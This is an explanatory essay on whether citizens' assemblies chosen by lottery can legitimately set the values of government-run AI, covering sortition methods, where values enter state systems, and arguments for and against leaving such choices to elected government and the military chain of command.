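# Can Public Deliberation Legitimately Set the Values of State-Run AI?

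## How citizens' assemblies work and where values enter a government's AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually 50 to 150, chosen by lottery to mirror the population. Over several weekends, the members learn about a public question, discuss it and vote on recommendations to a government or parliament. Assemblies are one kind of mini-public, the general name for groups of ordinary people brought together in this way to learn, deliberate and report a judgment. They have dealt with abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France and Britain. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has recorded 733 such processes from 1979 to 2023. Permanent bodies are still a small minority, but their number rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023.

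Governments also run artificial intelligence (AI) for their own purposes. Intelligence agencies use it to sort intercepted messages, police forces to match faces, and armed forces to pick out possible targets. Whoever writes the rules for such a system decides, for example, how many innocent people the police may stop for each suspect they find. That is a choice about values, and a mini-public could in principle make it or advise on it. Whether it could do so legitimately depends partly on what happens inside an assembly and partly on where values enter a government's AI.

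### From commission to official reply

A public authority starts the process. In 2019, for instance, six select committees of the British House of Commons commissioned an assembly on climate change. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* describes how it ran. Parliament hired Involve, a charity that specialises in public participation, to run the meetings, and the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit company, to recruit the members. The House of Commons paid £120,000 and two charitable foundations paid up to £220,000 each.

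Commissioners are supposed to keep their distance after that. According to *Before the Assembly*, part of a handbook by the non-profit research institute DemocracyNext, the independent team should make the final decisions about how the assembly runs. The British case fell short because parliamentary staff approved the plans. Their approval would matter more if the commissioner were a police force or an intelligence agency with a stake in the outcome.

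The commissioner also has a large say in the question. The British assembly had to advise on how the country should "meet its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050". The target was already law, so members could only debate how to meet it. DemocracyNext's *Choosing and wording the question* (2023) recommends sharing a dilemma instead of selling a solution, and avoiding yes-or-no questions. The wording could matter a good deal in an assembly on AI. "How should the police use live face recognition?" presupposes that they will use it, while "On what conditions, if any, may the police use it?" allows members to reject it.

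The next step is the lottery, or sortition, which has two rounds. Suppose the organisers send 20,000 letters to people chosen at random, and 1,000 of them volunteer for 100 seats. These proportions are realistic, since Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters and had 1,748 positive replies, a response rate of 5.8 per cent. Critics count this low rate against the whole method.

The volunteers will not resemble the country. Graduates, for example, accept such invitations more readily than other people. If graduates are 27 per cent of the population but 500 of the 1,000 volunteers, a simple random draw of 100 names would seat about 50 of them. So the organisers set a quota of 27 graduates and 73 non-graduates. Each graduate who volunteered then has a 5.4 per cent chance of a seat (27 in 500), and each non-graduate has a 14.6 per cent chance (73 in 500). The chances are unequal among volunteers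 but equal across everyone who was sent a letter. About 5,400 letters went to graduates and 14,600 to non-graduates, so in both groups one letter in 200 led to a seat.

Real lotteries apply many quotas at once. The British organisers used seven criteria: age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and level of concern about climate change. They slightly over-represented people with little or no concern, who filled 19 of the 108 places. An assembly on surveillance would also have to choose whether to set quotas by opinion. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes assemblies that would give or refuse consent to data collection on behalf of a whole population, and suggests balancing the members by their attitudes to privacy.

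When a panel must meet 20 or 30 quotas, a computer has to select it, and the choice of algorithm affects who gets in. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, tested the software then in common use on ten real lotteries. In one, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. The average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent, but some volunteers had a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, so they were effectively excluded. The researchers' replacement algorithm raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, to 2.6 per cent in that lottery.

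De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead aim to make every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Their rule is to draw 100 names, discard the draw if it fails the quotas, and repeat until one passes. This would take too long in practice, so they built a faster equivalent, which worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries. The method has some appeal for a sensitive subject because, once the quotas are fixed, the organisers have no discretion over who sits, and an outsider has as little chance as possible of guessing whom to bribe.

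The members then learn about the subject. In Britain four academics and officials, the "expert leads", drafted the programme and proposed speakers. An advisory panel ranging from the Confederation of British Industry to Greenpeace commented on every part of it. Forty-seven speakers appeared, some as "informants" who had to cover the range of opinion and others as "advocates" for their own view, and the members knew in advance which was which. DemocracyNext recommends a written briefing of 50 to 200 pages and time for extra witnesses chosen by the members. Balance is still hard to achieve. In the survey at the end of the British assembly, 78 per cent of members agreed that the information had been fair and balanced, which is a good score but was the lowest for any of the survey's nine statements.

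Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, each with a trained facilitator who keeps talkative members from crowding out quieter ones. The British organisers changed the seating every day so that members kept meeting new people. They also divided the assembly into three groups of about 36 to cover separate subjects, such as travel and home heating, so the recommendations on each of those subjects came from a third of the members.

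Assemblies draft and vote on recommendations in different ways. Guides such as DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* usually advise that members write the recommendations in their own words and keep only those that win 75 to 80 per cent of the vote. In practice, a simple majority is more common, often with a minority report, according to Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter in an OECD survey of the field. The British assembly partly voted on options that the organisers had prepared, which saved time and forced members to face the trade-offs but gave them somewhat less control over the text. Large majorities are normal. Kyi and colleagues cite figures from Lage and others in which three quarters of the proposals had the support of more than 90 per cent of members.

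The last step is the official reply. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* advises the commissioner to state publicly which recommendations it accepts and which it rejects, with reasons, and to report on progress after three months and then every six months. Ireland has a formal version of this. After its assembly on biodiversity loss delivered 159 recommendations, a parliamentary committee was to examine them and report to both chambers, and the government was then to answer each one and give a timetable for those it accepted (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2023). The government kept the power to reject recommendations, as governments nearly always do.

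### Other kinds of mini-public

Organisers often want something quicker or cheaper than an assembly. The figures in the first three rows below are averages that Česnulaitytė calculated from processes up to October 2019. Those averages don't include online opinion-mapping, and its row is a rough description.

| Form | People | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, usually with votes |
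| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 days over 2 weeks | One report on which the panel agrees |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Survey answers before and after discussion |
| Online opinion-mapping | Hundreds to many thousands | Minutes per person | A map of opinion groups and of the statements they share |

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Denmark's parliament, developed the consensus conference in 1987. A small lay panel spends a preparatory weekend deciding what to ask, publicly questions a panel of experts and then writes a report. James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the United States a year later. Its participants answer a questionnaire, hear experts, talk in small groups and answer the questionnaire again. The poll measures how their opinions shift with information, and they don't write recommendations.

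Online opinion-mapping has a looser design. On Polis, the best-known open-source program for it, anyone with the link can write a short statement and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. The software then groups people who vote alike and picks out statements with support in every group. Opinion-mapping usually has no lottery or learning phase, so strictly it is not a mini-public, although organisers often use it to gather material for one.

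Cost, like speed, favors citizens' juries over full assemblies. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends* reports that the average assembly cost about €1.8 million, while the average jury, a panel of some 34 people that meets for about four days, cost about €67,000. By 2019, public authorities had held 115 juries and only six full assemblies.

Mini-publics often dealt with technology between 1995 and 2005, and less often afterwards. Much of that work was called participatory technology assessment, in which a lay panel assesses a technology and its likely consequences on behalf of a parliament or agency. Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, explains its purpose with an argument from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that goals and means depend on each other. People cannot sensibly commit to a goal until they know what it costs and whether it is feasible, and a technical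 option has no merit until someone weighs it against what people want. Habermas therefore rejected the common view that politicians choose the goals and scientists supply the means, as well as the view that the facts settle everything and experts in effect govern. Hennen concludes that advice on technology needs the public as well as the experts.

Hennen, however, treats the lay panel as a form of policy advice, concedes that its direct effect on decisions is usually small, and would look instead for its resonance in political debate. Letting a mini-public *set* the values of state-run AI would give it a much larger role than participatory technology assessment was meant to give it.

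### Six places where values enter state-run AI

Assemblies on AI already exist. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains 20 proposals from 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland, who met in November 2025. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on the subject in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a party press release. The Irish proposal concerns AI's effects on society at large. An assembly on the state's own systems would have a narrower job, and its first difficulty would be finding the text it is supposed to change, since there are at least six candidates.

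| Where values enter | Who normally decides | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Yes, though an agency's legal interpretation of it may be secret |
| Executive directive | A president, minister or agency head | Often, sometimes with classified annexes; some directives are wholly secret |
| Purchase contract | Procurement officials and the supplier | Seldom in full |
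| Model specification and training | The supplier, or the agency's own engineers | Some companies publish the rules for their general products; versions for governments are more obscure |
| Rules for operators | The agency, police chief or military command | Police rules often; intelligence and military rules mostly not |
| Test thresholds | The technical staff and managers who accept the system | Rarely |

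Statutes set the outer limits. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, police may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as searching for a missing person. The act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Unless national law covers those systems, their limits have to come from sources further down the table.

A directive is an order from the executive to its own officials. It can be more specific than a statute because ministers can change it quickly, but it can still be vague. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone lower in the hierarchy has to decide what level is appropriate for a given weapon.

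When the government buys an AI system instead of building it, the contract becomes a third source of rules. AI companies' usage policies forbid certain applications, and the contract can apply those policies to the government or waive them. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use the model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. Any limits on use must then come from statute, including in fields where the legislature has passed none.

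The model's own values come from its makers. They may write a value specification, a document of rules and priorities about what the system should do, refuse or leave to a human, and they train the model with examples and ratings meant to match it. If an analyst asks a language model to list everyone who attended a legal protest, whether it complies, refuses or asks for a warrant number depends on that document and training. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the documents that guide their general-purpose models, but a model for an intelligence agency might not follow them.

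Operator rules govern how people use the system, including who may run a search, whether a second officer must confirm a match before an arrest, and how long the police keep footage. The military equivalents include rules of engagement, which states usually keep secret so that enemies cannot exploit them.

Choosing the thresholds requires value judgments as well as engineering. Suppose street cameras scan 100,000 faces in a day, of which 20 belong to people on a police watchlist. The software gives each face a similarity score, and the police choose the score that triggers an alert. At a loose setting, it catches 18 of the 20 suspects and flags one innocent person in 1,000, or about 100 a day. At a strict setting, it catches 14 suspects and flags one innocent person in 10,000, or about 10 a day. The strict setting therefore spares about 90 innocent people a day from suspicion but misses four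 more suspects. Engineers can't determine by measurement whether that trade-off is worth making, and the answer ought to differ between a list of shoplifters and a list of suspected bombers.

Each of these texts has to respect the law above it, but a choice near the bottom of the hierarchy can still make a higher rule ineffective. For example, a statute might require an officer to review every alert. With a loose alert threshold, a single officer has 118 alerts to review in an eight-hour shift, or about four minutes for each. With a strict threshold, the officer has 24 alerts and twenty minutes for each. The officer has the same legal duty at either setting, but much less time for judgment at the loose one. A mini-public could therefore recommend "meaningful human review", get those words into the statute, and still change very little if nobody carried the recommendation through to the operator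 rules and the threshold.

### What "legitimate" can mean

Legitimacy here means the right to make decisions that others should accept. The public may trust a body that lacks this right or dislike one that has it, so a poll about public confidence cannot show whether a body is legitimate. People who ask whether a decision was legitimate in this sense may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is who authorised the mini-public. A minister can point to an election and a statute, but a mini-public has no mandate from voters. On this view, it has only the authority that an office with the power to decide chooses to lend it. The Swiss assembly on AI had this problem however well it ran, because a university organised it, and a university has no authority over the police to lend.

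Another test is whether the procedure was fair and informed. For an assembly, this depends on who wrote the question, who could be selected, who picked the witnesses, and whether members had time to change their minds. An elected legislature can also do badly on this test. If it passes a surveillance bill in an afternoon without technical advice, it has followed a poor procedure even though it had the authority to pass the bill.

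The remaining question is whether the people the decision affects can accept the reasons for it. The American political philosopher John Rawls tied the legitimate use of political power to principles that citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. Nobody can endorse or reject a reason without knowing it, so this test requires a publicity condition, under which people bound by a rule must be able to learn the rule and the grounds for it. A secret alert threshold fails this condition whether an elected minister chose it after careful advice or a mini-public chose it. Military and foreign-intelligence systems raise a further problem because many of the people they affect live abroad and can neither vote in the election nor be drawn in the lottery.

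## The case for letting a randomly chosen public set the values

Reasonable, well-meaning people disagree about what a government's AI should do. One citizen would accept a hundred false alarms a day to catch a bomber, while another thinks the police should not scan faces at all. Supporters of citizens' assemblies start from such disagreements, but they give different reasons for letting people chosen by lottery decide. Their proposals also differ greatly in how much power they would take from a defence ministry.

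### A fair procedure for people who disagree

Researchers call an AI system "aligned" when it acts on the goals or values that someone has chosen for it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asks who should choose them. A system could, for example, give priority to the worst-off, imitate a virtuous person, or protect the bonds of a community. Gabriel argues that finding the correct moral theory would not settle the matter, because whoever found it could not prove it to everybody else. People who reason carefully from the same evidence still reach different views about how to live. Building one of those views into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it, and Gabriel warns that this could lead to domination.

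The task is then to find principles for a particular subject that free and equal people could agree on, even if their reasons differ. One person may oppose torture on religious grounds and another because it produces bad intelligence, and both can accept a rule against it. Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus". The argument holds even if experts are right, because a ministry's ethics adviser with the best view in the country about when a drone may fire would still be imposing that view on the public.

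Gabriel first considers human rights as the content of such a consensus, since people in many traditions accept them for different reasons. Rights would also limit what a national vote could authorise, because wide support for an oppressive practice does not make it acceptable to build that practice into AI. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they leave many choices open. A ban on arbitrary arrest, for example, does not determine where to set the alert threshold on a street camera.

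Gilad Abiri, a law professor, turns the idea of fairness into a procedure in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). The paper builds on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using a written list of principles to guide a model's training. Abiri thinks that when a company writes the list, the public still cannot follow how the system reaches a particular decision, and the list's writers do not represent any political community. Abiri proposes a national AI constitution that would apply to all powerful models used in a country, including the government's own.

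Abiri would have a country write it in four stages:

1. The government and schools teach the public what AI is and what such a constitution would do.
2. The public contributes ideas and concerns, through hearings, online consultations and citizens' assemblies.
3. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups drafts the text, partly out of public view so that its members can bargain.
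4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, for example by referendum or through an elected body.

Special courts would then hear complaints that a system had broken the constitution, and developers would use the rulings to train later models.

Citizens' assemblies have a modest part in this, contributing ideas at the second stage while somebody else writes the text. Abiri's later work offers even less support for giving a new body the final say. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Abiri argues that the rules for AI belong in places "a polity already treats as authoritative". In most countries that means a legislature or a court. But Abiri is writing there about whether the public believes an authority is legitimate, and an assembly could have a right to decide before the public had got used to it.

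A defence ministry would still have to make large concessions under the scheme. It could no longer order a powerful model trained on its own private rules, and an "any lawful use" clause in the contract could not override the constitution. Foreign adversaries could read the principles. If a court ruled against a targeting model already in service, the ministry might have to restrict or withdraw it and wait for a successor because, as Abiri accepts, developers cannot keep retraining models after release.

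### Why a lottery and not an election

Parliament is a fair procedure too, so the case for a lottery needs a further argument. A common one is that the people now in charge cannot do the job. In *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas point to the week in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then took him back. They conclude that companies are too caught up in internal politics to manage the risks of AI and that governments are too slow. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials make the decisions in private meetings with no political accountability.

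Both pieces are mainly about companies. The argument is arguably stronger when the state runs the system, because a ministry that writes the rules for its own surveillance software gains from loose ones, as does a governing party if the software can watch its opponents. People chosen by lot hold no office and don't face re-election. Antoine Vergne, who wants standing assemblies for AI, calls them "faster, fairer, and more tamper-proof" in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. The lottery does protect against bribery, but the speed claim is doubtful, since a full assembly usually takes most of a year and a legislature can pass an emergency bill in a day.

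Few supporters want assemblies to decide alone. According to the summary of her *Scaling Laws* interview (2026), Landemore thinks decisions about AI should not be left "solely" to elected officials, experts and companies. She still has to explain why people who were not in an assembly should accept its decisions, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that they have no good reason to.

### Whether a diverse group judges better

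Another of Landemore's reasons for bringing in ordinary people is that she expects them to make better decisions. She developed this argument in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013) and later applied it to selection by lottery. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, ideas like hers about combining random selection with deliberation inspired AI laboratories to fund research on democracy.

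The argument depends on what Landemore calls cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people see a problem and try to solve it. Suppose five engineers with similar training check a system that flags suspicious behaviour near an army base. They test it in poor light and bad weather, but none of them thinks of the traders at the local market, who arrive before dawn with large bags and wait in parked vans. A sixth engineer would probably miss this too, while a shopkeeper from the district would see it at once. The shopkeeper knows much less about software but adds more to the group by having different blind spots.

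Landemore draws here on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that, under certain conditions, a random group of varied problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial when stated correctly and supports no conclusion about real groups. The market example does not depend on the theorem, but without the theorem there is no general guarantee that a diverse group will outperform a more skilled one.

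If diversity does matter, a lottery has an advantage over an election, since elected chambers contain many graduates and few cleaners. Discussion then has to bring out what the members know. In a talk, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, describes how a 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertisements did this. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people, who sat at tables of ten. An idea went forward only if its author could persuade the other nine.

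The advantage of numbers, as distinct from diversity, comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and members make their mistakes independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member. The probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

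If each member is right 55 per cent of the time, the probability that all three members of a group are right is 0.55³, or 16.6 per cent, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8 per cent. The majority is therefore right 57.5 per cent of the time after rounding, slightly more often than a single member. For 101 members, the probability of exactly *k* correct votes is C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101−*k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives about 84 per cent. With 1,001 members, the figure is above 99.9 per cent.

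A committee of five experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time also reaches 84 per cent accuracy. So a large group whose members are barely better than a coin toss can match a small group whose members are much better. This result favours assemblies, but it depends heavily on the conditions.

In practice, independence is the first condition to fail, because all the members of an assembly hear the same witnesses. Suppose the briefing is sound on half of the questions and misleading on the rest. Each member is right 70 per cent of the time after a sound briefing and 40 per cent after a misleading one, which still averages 55. A majority of 101 members will almost always be right after a sound briefing, but only about 2 per cent of the time after a misleading one. Overall, the majority is right about 51 per cent of the time, which is worse than one member alone. Adding members doesn't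 help, because they all share the same source of error. Experts who trained together have this problem too.

Members must also be right more often than not. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 members is right only 16 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't establish how well lay people do on technical questions, so that has to be measured.

The worst difficulty in setting the values of state-run AI this way is that some questions have no independently correct answer. An assembly could be right or wrong about whether a setting flags one innocent person in 10,000. But there may be no correct answer to whether it is worth flagging 90 more innocent people a day to catch four more suspects, and if there isn't, nobody can have a 55 per cent chance of being right. Some philosophers think that moral questions have true answers, but they have no agreed way to check how often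 anyone finds them. A diverse assembly may still help with the question about suspects, because it is more likely to notice everyone who would be harmed. But if that question has no correct answer, the case for settling it by a vote has to rest on fairness.

A defence ministry that accepted Landemore's argument would have to give up control of how assembly members are briefed. Giving every member the same official slides would destroy the independence that the arithmetic relies on. The ministry would have to let critics and former operators give evidence, and ideally have small groups question different witnesses separately before sharing what they had learned. It would also have to listen to people with non-technical knowledge, such as those who live under the flight path of its drones. On matters of fact, it would still have good reason to overrule an assembly whenever its own specialists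 had a better record.

### An assembly that rival powers could trust

Even a ministry that wants stricter rules may fear that a rival country will not follow them. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly as part of the solution. Their essay followed a public exchange on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours. Both promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Landemore and Tang think such promises cannot stop the AI race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that holding back would give the other the advantage.

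They describe the situation as a "stag hunt", after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Every hunter would prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only from fear that someone else will.

In this kind of game, a government's trust in its rival can change what it does even when its interests stay the same. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival slowing down can expect 1.6 from slowing down itself, so it races. At 60 per cent it can expect 2.4, so it slows down.

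Landemore and Tang say that creating that confidence requires verification and a witness whom both sides believe. Evaluators can do some of the verification, but they cannot be the witness if a laboratory hires them and chooses the limits they measure it against. A rival company would have little reason to believe their report, and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang propose as the witness a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have appointed it, so neither could dismiss its findings as the other's propaganda.

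The assembly's independence would be hard to protect. If seats followed population, an assembly of 105 would have about 18 members from China and four from the United States. American officials might object to those proportions, and they would certainly ask what would happen to a Chinese member who voted against Beijing's position. Any government can put pressure on its own citizens at home, no matter who runs the lottery.

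It also matters whether the race is a stag hunt. Suppose that racing against a rival who slows down is worth 5 instead of 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and no witness, however trustworthy, can change that. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. This is plausible for systems that might escape human control, but less convincing for software that finds tanks in satellite images, where a general may reasonably think a lead is worth having.

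Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota called for a global assembly in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Landemore's August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a faster route with three tiers. First, AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and models would turn the answers into an interim text within months. People would then debate the text with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies would lead up to a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

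The first tier is hard to reconcile with the September proposal, since it would run on the platforms of the companies from which the assembly is supposed to be independent. Landemore accepts that the early text would have limited legitimacy and that AI models compress the world's moral diversity when they summarise it. She wants the United Nations to convene the last stage so that the companies do not own the process. The result would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations and might also lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies.

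A global lottery is at least feasible. The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which campaigners launched in 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland and other states, first met on 17 January 2026, according to DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026). Its 105 members came from more than 60 countries and territories and met by video twice a week for seven weeks (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). They discussed food and climate. Patel and Wilson, who both help to run the project, expected in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that work on AI would start in early 2026, but by January the organisers were planning it for later in the year. A related campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026. None of these bodies has yet served as a witness to an agreement between rival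 powers.

If it covered military models, the September proposal would be the most intrusive of all for a defence ministry. The ministry would have to declare the models it was training, including those at its contractors, and let inspectors check them. It would then have to let foreigners it had not vetted announce whether it was keeping its word. A declaration of principles, as in the August essay, would require much less. The ministry could sign it and change nothing, as many governments have done with human rights declarations.

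### Dividing the work into four tasks

The blogger Xiyue makes a more cautious version of the case, in which assemblies do only the work that suits them. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) splits the governance of AI into four tasks. The right-hand column below applies them to an imaginary air-defence system that uses AI to identify incoming aircraft.

| Task | Who does it | Example |
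|---|---|---|
| Stating values | An assembly | How much risk to airliners is acceptable in return for protecting a city? |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | Specialists | Why did the software classify an airliner as a missile? |
| Choosing an emergency response | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped to fix in advance | Should the system stay on during an attack? |
| Reviewing conduct afterwards | An assembly | Did the commander and the ministry act within the limits? |

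Stating values takes judgement about common purposes and acceptable risk, and it can usually wait a few months. But diagnosis has to be quick, requires specialised knowledge, and involves details that could be dangerous if they spread. Xiyue adds that this does not mean citizens are ignorant or incapable.

In an emergency, officials must act quickly but stay within limits that the public has accepted. Xiyue proposes that the assembly debate those limits beforehand. For the air-defence system, it might recommend letting the software fire without human approval at drones and missiles, but never at an aircraft that could have people on board. It might also recommend that any wider permission lapse after 72 hours unless a minister renews it. The commander would then know which orders were out of bounds and would not need to consult anyone during an attack.

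This division avoids the usual complaint that a hundred amateurs cannot run a weapons system. It also fits easily with existing government, since the ministry itself could commission the assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) takes a similarly gradual approach. Its "Democracy Levels" mark milestones towards democratic control and allow for processes that governments and companies commission.

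The tasks are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Members cannot decide how much risk to airliners is acceptable until they know how the risk changes with the settings, and they have to learn that from the engineers and officials whose system is under discussion. Reviewing conduct also depends on the specialists' diagnosis. The assembly has little to review if investigators blame a faulty radar, but a great deal to review if they find that a manager loosened the threshold to pass a test.

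The evidence for the first task is also weaker than Xiyue implies. The post's example is the French climate convention of 2019–20, which turned an emissions target into policies and considered who should bear the burden. This did involve judgments about values, but as in Britain, someone else had set the target. In defence, the equivalent would be a ministry deciding to buy the air-defence system, then asking citizens only how to use it.

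Under the bounded version, a ministry would have to convene the assembly before signing the contract, while the answers could still affect the design. Its lawyers and engineers would turn the recommendations into operator rules and test thresholds, and explain in writing any that they rejected. The system would have to log what it detected, what it recommended and who approved each shot. After an incident, a new panel would need to see enough of that log to judge for itself what happened rather than rely on the ministry's summary, even though much of the log would probably be secret.

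## The case for leaving the values to elected government and the military chain of command

Even the most cautious proposal for assemblies would have a defence ministry explain itself to unelected people whom nobody can dismiss. Critics think this reverses the proper relationship. A democracy already has a way to decide what its army and police may do: voters choose a government, the legislature passes laws, ministers and commanders give orders within those laws, and courts hear complaints. They argue that these institutions should also set the values of state-run AI, and that anyone dissatisfied with the institutions should improve them instead of setting up a rival.

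### A government that voters can dismiss

The main argument is that voters can punish a government for a bad decision. Suppose a government lets an AI system choose targets with little human checking, and the system kills a family it has mistaken for a gun crew. Ministers know in advance that voters can remove the government at the next election, so they have a reason to ask hard questions before they approve the system. If an assembly chosen by lottery had made the decision, its hundred members would have gone home months earlier. Nobody could punish them for carelessness, because they would have no office to lose and few voters would know their names. Supporters of the lottery count it as a strength that members never face re-election, because they have no votes to chase.

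In a large state, this accountability runs through several people. Voters elect a president or parliament that puts a minister in charge of the armed forces. The minister directs commanders, who direct the people operating the system. Each can dismiss or discipline the next, so voters can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below. An assembly with binding powers would be outside this chain, so a minister could truthfully tell voters that the assembly had set the rule.

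Commanders can also be prosecuted for war crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, a commander can be convicted if they knew or should have known about the crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Suppose an assembly decides how far from a hospital an armed drone must stay, and the distance turns out to be too short. A commander who kept to that distance would have a good defence, and the members of the assembly would have committed no crime. Defenders of the chain of command conclude that the person held responsible for a decision should be the one who makes it.

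Commanders also have to make some decisions faster than an assembly can. If an enemy starts jamming the radio links between drones and their operators, a commander has to decide within days whether the drones may carry on without a human or must stay on the ground. An average assembly spreads its meetings over 47 weeks. It could set limits in peacetime, as Xiyue proposes, but those limits would cover only the situations its members had thought of, and a capable enemy would look for situations they had missed.

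Finally, society has already written many of its limits on government into law. Constitutions restrict searches, statutes govern wiretaps, and the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians whether a soldier or a computer picks the target. Elected legislators passed or accepted these rules and can change them. On this reasoning, a government that asks for an AI model it may use for any lawful purpose is asking only for the freedom that the people's representatives have left it.

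In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) makes a related case about AI in general, arguing against the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. Himmelreich objects that this demand does not answer a real need for legitimacy and that the participation it calls for would duplicate existing institutions. Himmelreich also argues that participation takes time and money and burdens people unfairly, that public attention has its own moral blind spots, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand.

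The objection about legitimacy is weaker for state-run AI than for AI in general, because software that helps the police decide whom to stop plainly needs a public mandate, while a film-recommendation program hardly does. The objection about duplication is stronger, because the police already answer to ministers, legislators and judges, while a technology company may answer to no public body. Himmelreich proposes making the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic, rather than letting governments do as they like. This might mean staffing legislative committees better or requiring agencies to publish their reasons.

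*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight common arguments against democratizing AI seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. The objection about duplication, at least, applies only if an elected body has already considered the question. For example, if a legislature has debated how accurate a watchlist system must be, an assembly on the same question adds little.

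### The view in two American documents

The United States has put this view into practice more explicitly than most countries. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the new name for the Defense Department), signed a strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first". The strategy treats military AI as a race (Department of War, 2026). New models must be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, whereas an average citizens' assembly would take about eleven months. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The department considers delay more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", so it will tolerate some systems that do not reliably do what their users intend.

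Hegseth's section on "responsible AI" is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon had used "responsible AI" for the ethical principles it adopted in 2020, after public listening sessions the year before. Hegseth's section bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers' usage policies could limit lawful military applications. It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

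Someone still has to make value judgments when the supplier's policy no longer applies, such as whether a model's reluctance to help with a task is ideology or sensible caution. The strategy gives that decision to the department's own AI office, which had to write benchmarks for "objectivity" within 90 days.

President Trump extended the approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must bring in advanced models from several suppliers and test them for reliability and security. They must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act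 against the policy, but they may grant waivers of up to a year.

The memorandum forbids the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. The memorandum sets no specific limit on weapons, but it requires Hegseth to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command".

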